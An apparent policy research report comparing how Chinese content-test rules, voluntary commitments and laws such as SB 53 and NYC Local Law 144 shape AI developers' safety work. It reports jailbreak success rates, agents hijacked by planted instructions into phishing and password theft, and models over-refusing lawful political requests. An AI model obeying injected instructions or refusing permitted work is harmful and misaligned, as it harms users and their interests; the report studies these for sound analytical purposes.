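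Both documents list 31 risks. Eight are listed as violations of socialist core values. They include subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by sex, age or health. Five are commercial violations, such as copying protected work or revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or endangering someone's health. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

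### How a developer tests a model before filing

Testing starts with the training data. A developer samples each source, such as a website, before collecting from it. If more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", which mostly means containing one of the listed risks, the developer must leave the source out. After collecting the data, the developer samples them again, filters everything, and checks the result by hand and with software.

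The developer also builds three banks of questions. The first is meant to draw out all 31 risks, the second contains questions the model should refuse, and the third questions it should answer. Staff pick questions at random, put them to the model and mark the replies. For the first bank, the 2024 document requires three rounds of marking: by hand, by searching for keywords from a library of about 10,000, and with a classifier (a model trained to recognise the listed risks).

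| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96 per cent free of listed risks |
| Training data, with software | 10 per cent of the data | 98 per cent free of listed risks |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 | 90 per cent free of listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95 per cent refused |
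| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5 per cent refused |

TC260 made the pass marks compulsory but only recommended the sizes of the question banks. The national standard keeps the 90 per cent mark among its main requirements and moves the other marks in the table to an appendix of reference methods.

The 90 per cent mark applies to all the risks combined, so a model can do badly on one and still pass. Suppose a developer builds the smallest recommended bank of 2,000 questions, with 20 about endangering someone's physical or mental health. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of these, and a model that answered all ten dangerously would lose one percentage point. The eight core-values risks must have at least 50 questions each, or 400 in all, so about 200 would appear in the sample, and a model that failed more than half of them could not pass.

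The refusal test is stricter, since a model may answer at most 15 of 300 questions that it should refuse. These questions must cover the core-values and discrimination risks but needn't cover the other 14. The third bank must include ordinary questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, which the model has to answer. A developer therefore can't pass by making its model refuse everything political instead of only the provocative questions.

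The company may test the model itself or hire an outside agency. It marks each provision in its report as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", attaches evidence, and submits the report when it files. If the company did the work itself, its legal representative and the people in charge of the safety and legal assessments all sign the report. After filing, the company should update its keywords weekly and its questions monthly, and it must assess the model again after an important update.

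The 2024 document guards against crowding out by letting a developer replace a specified measure with its own if it proves that its own is equally effective. But the developer still has to mark the provision as "does not conform", which lowers its overall result from "fully met" to "partially met". A cautious company would probably rather use the specified measure.

TC260 also told developers to watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself, or helps with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. It set no test questions or pass mark for these dangers, and the requirements in the national standard no longer mention them. A tester could still penalize instructions for a weapon as a danger to health or as content prohibited by law. Developers must also monitor for malicious inputs, but there is no pass mark for how well a model resists jailbreaks.

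### Refusals on political questions

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in most cases 100 times each. They chose subjects such as protests, dissidents and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and some were badly wrong. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

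Chinese training data might explain part of the difference, because decades of censorship have removed many subjects from the Chinese internet. If it explained everything, Chinese models should behave much more like American ones in English. They did refuse less in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of skill or money can't explain it. Pan and Xu consider regulation a likely cause but stress that their study can't prove it.

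Their evidence on timing is weaker. ChatGLM, which refused least, was based on a version released before the 2023 rules took effect. But it came from Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, whose recent models also filter little. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts repeating factual claims critical of China, for example that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 complied with 92 per cent of these requests, compared with 99 per cent for uncontroversial claims. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the figures were 18 and 96 per cent. The developer may therefore matter more than the release date. However, the requests were in English, and Z.ai may filter more heavily in the service it offers inside China.

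Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 29 per cent of those set in an invented place. Moonshot's Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities.

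The models also refused more often when a request involved organising people, even in support of the government. They refused 54 per cent of requests to organise pro-government activity, compared with 24 per cent of requests to express pro-government opinions. Earlier research on Chinese social media censorship similarly found that officials worried more about collective action than about criticism. Nothing on the list of 31 risks plainly covers a peaceful rally for the government, so developers seem to be anticipating what officials want as well as following the list.

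American models showed a milder version of this pattern, refusing 23 per cent of requests set in China and none set in the foreign democracy, so some of the effect can arise without Chinese law. Training data may contribute, since Fortune (2026) reports a study in *Nature* that found several American models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media.

DeepSeek's successive models provide better evidence of deliberate changes. The China Media Project (2025) found that V3 gave complete answers to sensitive questions in Chinese 52 per cent of the time, but the first version of R1 did so only 30 per cent. The next version, R1-0528, gave more stock answers that read like official statements. DeepSeek built both versions of R1 on V3, so differences in the original training data can't easily explain the change. R1-0528 came out about a month after officials issued the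 national standard and during a CAC campaign against the misuse of AI.

Companies may also use stock answers to pass the test. A company fails if its model refuses too many ordinary questions about China, but reciting the official position counts as an answer. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models deflected political requests in similar ways, such as by pointing users to official channels, in 23 per cent of their answers in Chinese but only 2 per cent in English. A study that counts only refusals will miss many of these answers.

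The CAC reports that enforcement changed what companies did. According to its account of the 2025 campaign, cited by Pan and Xu, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The regulator had an incentive to describe its campaign as a success, but its account describes specific changes at named companies.

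### Resistance to harmful requests

The best-known comparison on other kinds of harm is a September 2025 evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In some simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails or stole passwords.

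CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The test used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Together these results suggest that DeepSeek put its effort into political content and neglected other harms.

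CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The figures may still be accurate, but an agency with an interest in promoting American AI chose the tests and the comparison. The figures are also old. CAISI reports that its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, so it didn't show whether the newer model resists jailbreaks better.

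Academic researchers have found a less clear difference. Liu and colleagues compared how often models refused harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, and other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests. But the study had only four models from each country, and about a quarter of the possible ways to split the eight models into two groups produced a gap at least that large. The difference also disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini.

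Quelle and colleagues tested for a different harm by asking models to write posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state propaganda. They counted a model as complying if its post was at least as harmful as the original claim.

| Model | Developer | Propaganda claims | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 13% | 70% | 83% |
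| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 78% | 97% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | Mistral | 91% | 96% | 98% |

The Chinese models' rankings are spread across the table. Kimi K3 helped with propaganda less often than OpenAI's model, although a filter that blocks sensitive subjects would also stop some propaganda. The service run by Kimi's developer, Moonshot, rejected 55 of 200 requests about claims critical of China before the model could answer.

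The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the most recent result on hacking and biology. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible military or criminal uses. The model refused none, though it was only a few months behind leading American models in these fields.

### What developers have promised beyond the tests

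Chinese developers have also made commitments on dangers that the required tests hardly cover. In December 2024, 17 companies including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek signed AI Safety Commitments, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Five more companies signed a July 2025 update, which called on companies to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations.

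The commitments are only partly evidence of the companies' own judgement, because a state-backed industry alliance organised the first version. A company might sign to please officials or to influence future rules. The passage on frontier risks also includes no level of danger at which a company must act, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken its commitments.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a more detailed Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in the same month. It proposes ways to identify, evaluate and reduce catastrophic risks, much as Western safety frameworks do. The laboratory had helped draft the 2024 test requirements, so at least one institution behind the official tests saw a need for work on catastrophic risks too. But its publication doesn't commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to follow the framework.

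Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, also signed the international Seoul commitments of 2024, which included a promise not to release a model whose risks it couldn't keep at a tolerable level. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, which suggests that signing had little effect on how the model responds to dangerous requests. This doesn't prove that Z.ai broke its promise, since the company could set its own limit.

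### Whether the law explains the weaker safeguards

Open release may explain much of the difference in resistance to harmful requests. DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models without the companies' filters. UK AISI notes that open release leaves developers with fewer safeguards, because they can't monitor use or screen conversations. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights rather than the company's own service. CAISI therefore didn't test any filters DeepSeek uses on that service.

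Results from Western open models also support this explanation. Google's open Gemma model wrote propaganda posts more often than its closed Gemini models, and Mistral's small open models did so more often than any Chinese model tested. Neither company designs its models to pass China's required content tests. Gemma and Gemini differ in other ways too, so openness may not explain the whole gap.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's model repeated the Party's narratives even when run from downloaded weights, so open release can't explain its political answers. DeepSeek had evidently trained political behaviour that survived release, so it might have done more to make the model's refusals of malicious requests survive too. This contrast is limited evidence that the law set the company's priorities, because CAISI's two headline figures aren't directly comparable. One measures how often the model repeated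 political narratives, and the other measures how often it complied with harmful requests under a jailbreak.

Jailbreak experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that political refusals are fragile too. Their automated attacks overcame 74.5 per cent of the Chinese models' refusals of authoritarian requests in English. Those requests weren't mainly criticism of China that officials want to suppress. Still, the result makes it less likely that Chinese developers built strong defences for politics and weak ones for everything else. They may have built refusals that work on plainly worded questions, which is roughly what the required test measures.

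Budgets could matter as well. Anthropic needed researchers, engineers and customer staff to make its jailbreak filters work, and a smaller company may not be able to afford them. A developer that trails the leaders may also think its model adds little danger. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. That argument is weaker for an open model, because criminals can remove its safeguards, which they couldn't do with an older American model used through its developer's service.

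In CAISI's test, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of Party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Some of this variation may be because the model has different users in different languages. The 2024 requirements cover services for the public in China, so Moonshot had a legal reason to concentrate on answers in Chinese. It also had a commercial reason to avoid annoying foreign customers with propaganda.

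Chinese law gave developers a strong reason to control political answers and little reason to defend against jailbreaks or weapons requests, and several of them did little about those dangers on their own. This explanation is simpler than the idea that political filtering crowded out other safety work, and it better fits the results from two companies, though two are too few to settle the matter. If filtering had crowded out other safety work, the developers that filter least should resist harmful requests best. But Z.ai does little political filtering in English and had no refusals in SaferAI's test, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 filters heavily and resists propaganda requests relatively well.

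## What studies across many companies show

Researchers have also studied safety work across dozens or hundreds of companies by interviewing staff, comparing documents and checking whether companies kept their promises. These studies reveal patterns that single cases such as Z.ai and Moonshot can't, but a pattern alone doesn't show what the law contributed to it.

### What practitioners say about regulation

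Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of "responsible AI" work in industry, a term that covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. Their review came out in August 2026 and included papers up to August 2025. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 people each, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Some used more than one method. Only two ran controlled experiments.

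Practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of these issues than those elsewhere, and often said they had learned about privacy and security through the GDPR. In all four surveys that compared priorities, practitioners ranked privacy first. This fits the idea that people pay attention to what the law covers. But Americans and Britons more often learned about responsible AI from their employer's policies, and Australians from their government's AI ethics principles, which are voluntary. A gap between Europe and the United States could also reflect culture rather than the GDPR, since one of the studies traced German attitudes partly to the country's tradition of works councils.

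The evidence that regulation increases budgets for responsible AI work is more specific. More than 120 of the papers report that companies gave this work a lower priority than building and releasing products. Practitioners in several studies overcame this by warning their managers that the company could break a current or future law. The argument worked best in companies that already had legal and compliance departments, because those departments could get leaders' attention. In the staff-weeks example, this would be a law that increases the safety budget. But practitioners also won support by pointing to the company's reputation, to customers who wanted explanations of a model's decisions, and to tools that made the work cheaper.

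Companies often acted before a law applied to them. In their advice to policymakers, Deng and colleagues note that the prospect of regulation led companies to write internal policies, create specialist jobs and set aside money, even when no regulator could yet enforce anything. This makes the timing of a safety measure weaker evidence of why a company adopted it.

More money and procedures didn't always improve the work. In finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave anyone the skills or support to do it properly. Practitioners in many studies feared that their documentation was turning into box-ticking. They mostly blamed a lack of time and staff, which can undermine a voluntary programme as easily as a compulsory one.

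*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 22 hours spent in meetings and working sessions at one technology company in 2023. A governance team had prepared templates for assessing a project's risks, but the data scientists largely ignored them. One developer said she would use the templates only if the company made her. Another team filled them in after finishing its work, solely to show clients that it had complied. Pressure from clients can therefore lead to box-ticking even without a law.

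The researchers then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular interest in responsible AI. Some read surprising and detailed stories about how an AI system might hurt someone, and others read more generic ones. Those who read the vivid stories spent ten times as long looking for possible harms and found five times as many new categories of harm. The same form can therefore produce very different work depending on how much the person filling it in cares, which is much harder for a law to bring about than the completion of a form.

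Deng and colleagues draw on the 161 studies to recommend rules that fit the stages in which companies build AI. They want regulators to ask for trained staff and clear ways to escalate concerns, and to make companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. They consider this more useful than long reports or fixed templates. They also want lawmakers to write rules that officials can update.

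These recommendations rest mainly on what practitioners told researchers. An engineer may know that a budget grew after the GDPR but not why the executives approved it. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably also care about it more than their colleagues do. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as models that score loan applicants. Deng and colleagues say that researchers still need to study frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI.

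### How companies revise their safety frameworks

Zhu studied company documents, which don't depend on anyone's memory or candour. The study compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions of safety frameworks from seven companies and coded 710 commitments, counting any statement that the company does, will or may do something. Zhu classed a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who was responsible, how firmly the company was bound, what it would disclose or what would happen as a result. Replacing "we will commission outside tests" with "we may commission outside tests" would be material, but wording the same promise more clearly would not.

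Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75 per cent) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies also added 173 commitments. If every addition counts as an improvement, those 230 make up slightly less than half of all material changes. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because dropping a promise to pause development counts the same as dropping a promise to update a list.

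Zhu also asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. Suppose a company stops promising to test its models every six months. If it writes "we now test less often" in its changelog, Zhu counts the change as announced. If it writes only "we updated our approach to testing", the change is partially announced. If it doesn't mention testing, the change is silent.

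The companies published an account of what had changed for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They failed to announce 64 per cent of these changes clearly, including 30 per cent that they did not announce at all. For example, OpenAI's first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The second version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

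| Kind of change | Number | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 70% |
| Newly added | 151 | 62% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% |

In seven of the eight revisions, companies were more open about strengthening promises than about weakening them. Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is that large organisations divide up their work, so the people who write a changelog may not know about every edit. That would explain why they miss some changes, but not why they miss more of the unflattering ones. The second is that organisations advertise the formal rules they adopt and say less about relaxing them, which fits the pattern better. Zhu doesn't accuse anyone of deliberately hiding changes, since staff may just be keener to write about what they have added.

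The count leaves out five Anthropic revisions because the company published them with redlines, which show every edit. Zhu checked one of them and found that the redline marked all five material changes. The 64 per cent figure therefore covers only revisions without redlines, and Anthropic's overall record is better than its share of that figure suggests.

The study comes closest to testing the law's effect when it compares revisions made before and after SB 53 took effect. Companies failed to clearly announce 60 per cent of changes in the three earlier revisions and 67 per cent in the five later ones. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly, from 78 to 72 per cent. Zhu draws no conclusion about cause from so few revisions. Also, only the later group includes Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver, and more than a third of its changes come from version 3.0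 of Anthropic's voluntary policy, to which the law's duty to justify revisions didn't apply. Still, the result makes it unlikely that SB 53 caused a large, immediate improvement across the industry.

A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments, and Zhu then individually checked 244 of them and a small sample of the rest. Fresh runs of the model later repeated the coding, and Zhu re-examined every commitment where the results differed from the earlier coding. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. Their coding mostly matched Zhu's on which changes were material and in which direction, but agreement on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partially fell below the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The two models still put the share of changes not clearly announced at 52 and 55 per cent in that sample, compared with Zhu's 58.

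No person other than Zhu checked the coding, and models from the same family may make the same mistakes. Anthropic makes Claude, and its frameworks are among those studied. Zhu has released the texts, codes and quotations, so other researchers can repeat the work with human coders.

### Twelve frameworks scored against other dangerous industries

A company can weaken its safety framework and still have a better one than its competitors. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks of twelve companies using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion and weighted the scores. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8.

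No company scored more than 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Hardly any company described a way to discover kinds of danger it hadn't already listed. More than half didn't mention an executive responsible for risk, which is a standard post in a bank.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. A competitor had usually already published something better, so lack of knowledge can't explain most of the low scores. The gap was widest in governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions. Companies could borrow much of their governance from older industries without any new science.

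All twelve companies had voluntarily promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a framework, but their scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent. Six other signatories, including the French developer Mistral, had not published one. The promise evidently left much to each company's priorities. The scores can't show whether a law would have narrowed the range, but researchers can use them as a baseline from just before SB 53 took effect.

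Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies promised in their documents, and they gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will". If a company's lawyers soften a promise so that the company is less likely to be fined, its score falls even if its engineers carry on as before. A company can also earn points for a promise it doesn't keep. xAI said in its framework that it would share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual report.

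Rankings change when assessors also look at conduct. Meta scored 21 per cent in this study and Google DeepMind 20, but AI Lab Watch, a website that considers companies' wider safety practices, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. The study's researchers work for SaferAI, which also helped G42, the Emirati company that came third, write its framework.

### Promises made to the White House

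In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and label AI-generated images and sound. Nobody could fine them for breaking these promises, so their record offers some evidence of what companies do when the law doesn't compel them.

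Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the promises into 30 specific actions and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had taken them by the end of 2024. The average company had taken 53 per cent of the actions. OpenAI did best, with 83 per cent, and Apple worst, with 13.

Companies were much more likely to keep promises that served their own interests. All 16 published descriptions of what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information about risks with the government. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated content, but half of them got full marks because they made no image or audio models and so had nothing to label. The other half still averaged 84 per cent.

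Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. The low scores probably reflect secrecy more than weak security, because Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what a company had made public, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves. Some of the eleven were probably doing more than they disclosed.

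The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 per cent. The researchers suspect the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better, which would mean many companies were promising what they already did. The study has no measurements from before July 2023 and no comparable group of companies that didn't sign, so it can't show how much the promises changed companies' behaviour.

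A company could also follow the wording of a promise without achieving its purpose. The commitments included rewards for outsiders who found flaws in AI systems. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, reports that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, and that OpenAI's excluded all problems with its models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that even such a programme "arguably complies with the commitment" because the wording was so vague.

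### Transparency scores that fell as new laws arrived

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they published 100 kinds of information about their main model, from the sources of its training data to how people use it. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

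Most of the fall in scores reflects changes in the study rather than in companies' behaviour. The researchers replaced many of the questions, added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and searched for the information themselves when a company didn't send a report. Changes at companies scored in both years are more informative, though the new questions affect those too. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Such different results under much the same laws suggest that the companies' own decisions mattered a great deal. Wan and colleagues likewise conclude that the scores mainly reflect how much each company prioritises transparency.

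Companies that signed the EU Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that didn't. This is weak evidence that the Code raised scores, because companies chose whether to sign, as Meta did when it refused, and those that already published more had less to lose by signing. Most of the difference also came from information such as usage policies, which have little to do with the severe risks in the Code's safety chapter.

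IBM voluntarily disclosed six kinds of information that no other company did. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than people who use a chatbot at home. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

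### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a binding rule that has been in force long enough for researchers to study its effects. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to make hiring or promotion decisions have had to get an independent audit of the tool for racial and gender bias every year, post the results online, and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

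About five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audits (about 5 per cent of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3 per cent). The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used a tool the law covers, and others may have posted an audit where nobody could find it or notified applicants by email.

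Many employers could also have decided that the law didn't apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, an employer that counts a software ranking of applicants as half of its decision and two interviews as a quarter each needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and counts all three equally doesn't. Outsiders can't see these weights, so the researchers could count employers that complied but not those that broke the law. They call this situation "null compliance".

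An employer with a biased tool had good reason not to publish its audit, and this probably affected which audits the public saw. The researchers calculated that the fines would total at most $547,500 a year, while an unfavourable audit could help rejected applicants win much more in a discrimination case. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group, so a tool that accepted 62 per cent of one group and 42 per cent of another would have a ratio of 0.68. American employers generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Either most of the tools were fair by this measure, or employers with worse results kept them private.

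The state comptroller later examined how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In December 2025, the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints badly and checked compliance inaccurately, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 among the same 32, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). So some of the silence that the students found may have been unlawful, though employers had little reason to fear a fine either way.

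### Symbolic compliance

Symbolic compliance means meeting the wording of a rule with documents or procedures that change little in practice. Deng and colleagues trace the idea to Edelman's research on how American companies responded to laws against discrimination. The laws were vague about what employers had to do, so companies set up personnel departments and complaint procedures. Courts then accepted these as evidence of good faith, even where companies hadn't changed how they treated workers. Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy law.

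Local Law 144 makes symbolic compliance easy because it sets no limit on bias. An employer could post an audit showing that its tool accepts Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants, keep using the tool and still comply with the city's law, though it might lose a case under federal discrimination law. The city was relying on applicants to avoid employers whose audits showed bias, which would push employers to choose fairer tools. But applicants can only do this if they can find and understand the audits, which the students often struggled to do.

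Most of the 391 employers can't have complied symbolically in this way, because they published nothing. Avoidance and symbolic compliance need different remedies. A city can reduce avoidance by defining more clearly which tools the law covers and by inspecting employers without waiting for complaints. Symbolic compliance would continue even with perfect enforcement, unless the law also specified what an employer must do about a bad result.

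The audits also cover only race and gender. In 2023, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled its first case over bias in automated hiring, which involved software that rejected older applicants. An employer that spends its whole testing budget on the required audit could miss this kind of bias, which would be a small example of crowding out.

The law makes employers responsible, but most of them rent their tools from other companies. An employer usually can't see a tool's training data or change how it works, so even one that takes a bad audit seriously may only be able to complain to the supplier or switch to another one. The city chose this approach because it can regulate local employers but not software companies based elsewhere. Low compliance in New York is therefore weak evidence of how a developer such as OpenAI would respond to a legal duty of its own.

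SB 53 and the Illinois law avoid some of these problems because they apply directly to developers and their thresholds make it harder for a company to define itself as exempt. But they also set no standard for how demanding a developer's framework must be, so a developer with an undemanding one could pass the Illinois audit every year without making its models any safer.

### The missing comparison

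To measure a law's effect, researchers would need to compare similar companies under different rules, before and after the rules change. Wang and colleagues found little evidence of any kind on whether voluntary or compulsory rules for AI work better, partly because most of these rules are new.

Researchers could estimate SB 53's effect by comparing companies just above and just below its $500 million revenue threshold. Suppose that, from a list of 50 safety practices, the larger companies follow an average of 20 before the law and 30 after it, while the smaller ones go from 18 to 25. The smaller companies added seven practices even though most of the law's duties don't apply to them, so the best estimate of the law's effect would be the difference between the two increases, or three practices. Researchers who studied only the larger companies would attribute all ten of their added practices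 to the law.

Comparing companies just above and below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would show little, because very few companies train models large enough for the law to apply, and even fewer have revenue close to that amount. Companies below the threshold may also prepare to cross it, or copy their larger competitors, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it is. Comparing states wouldn't help much either, because a developer that sells its models across the country has to follow the laws of California, New York and Illinois at the same time.

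Hiring tools would be easier to study because far more companies use them. Researchers could compare employers in New York City with similar ones in nearby New Jersey, before and after July 2023. They would need to know which tools each employer used and whom it rejected, but Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to publish that information. The students could see only websites, while an agency with the power to demand records could collect the rest.

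An experiment could answer part of the question without waiting for a new law. Nahar and colleagues gave practitioners different stories and measured how many possible harms they found. Researchers could give every team the same risk assessment, telling a random half that the law requires it and the other half that their company recommends it. Comparing the results would show whether a legal duty makes people look harder for harms or only makes them more likely to fill in the form.
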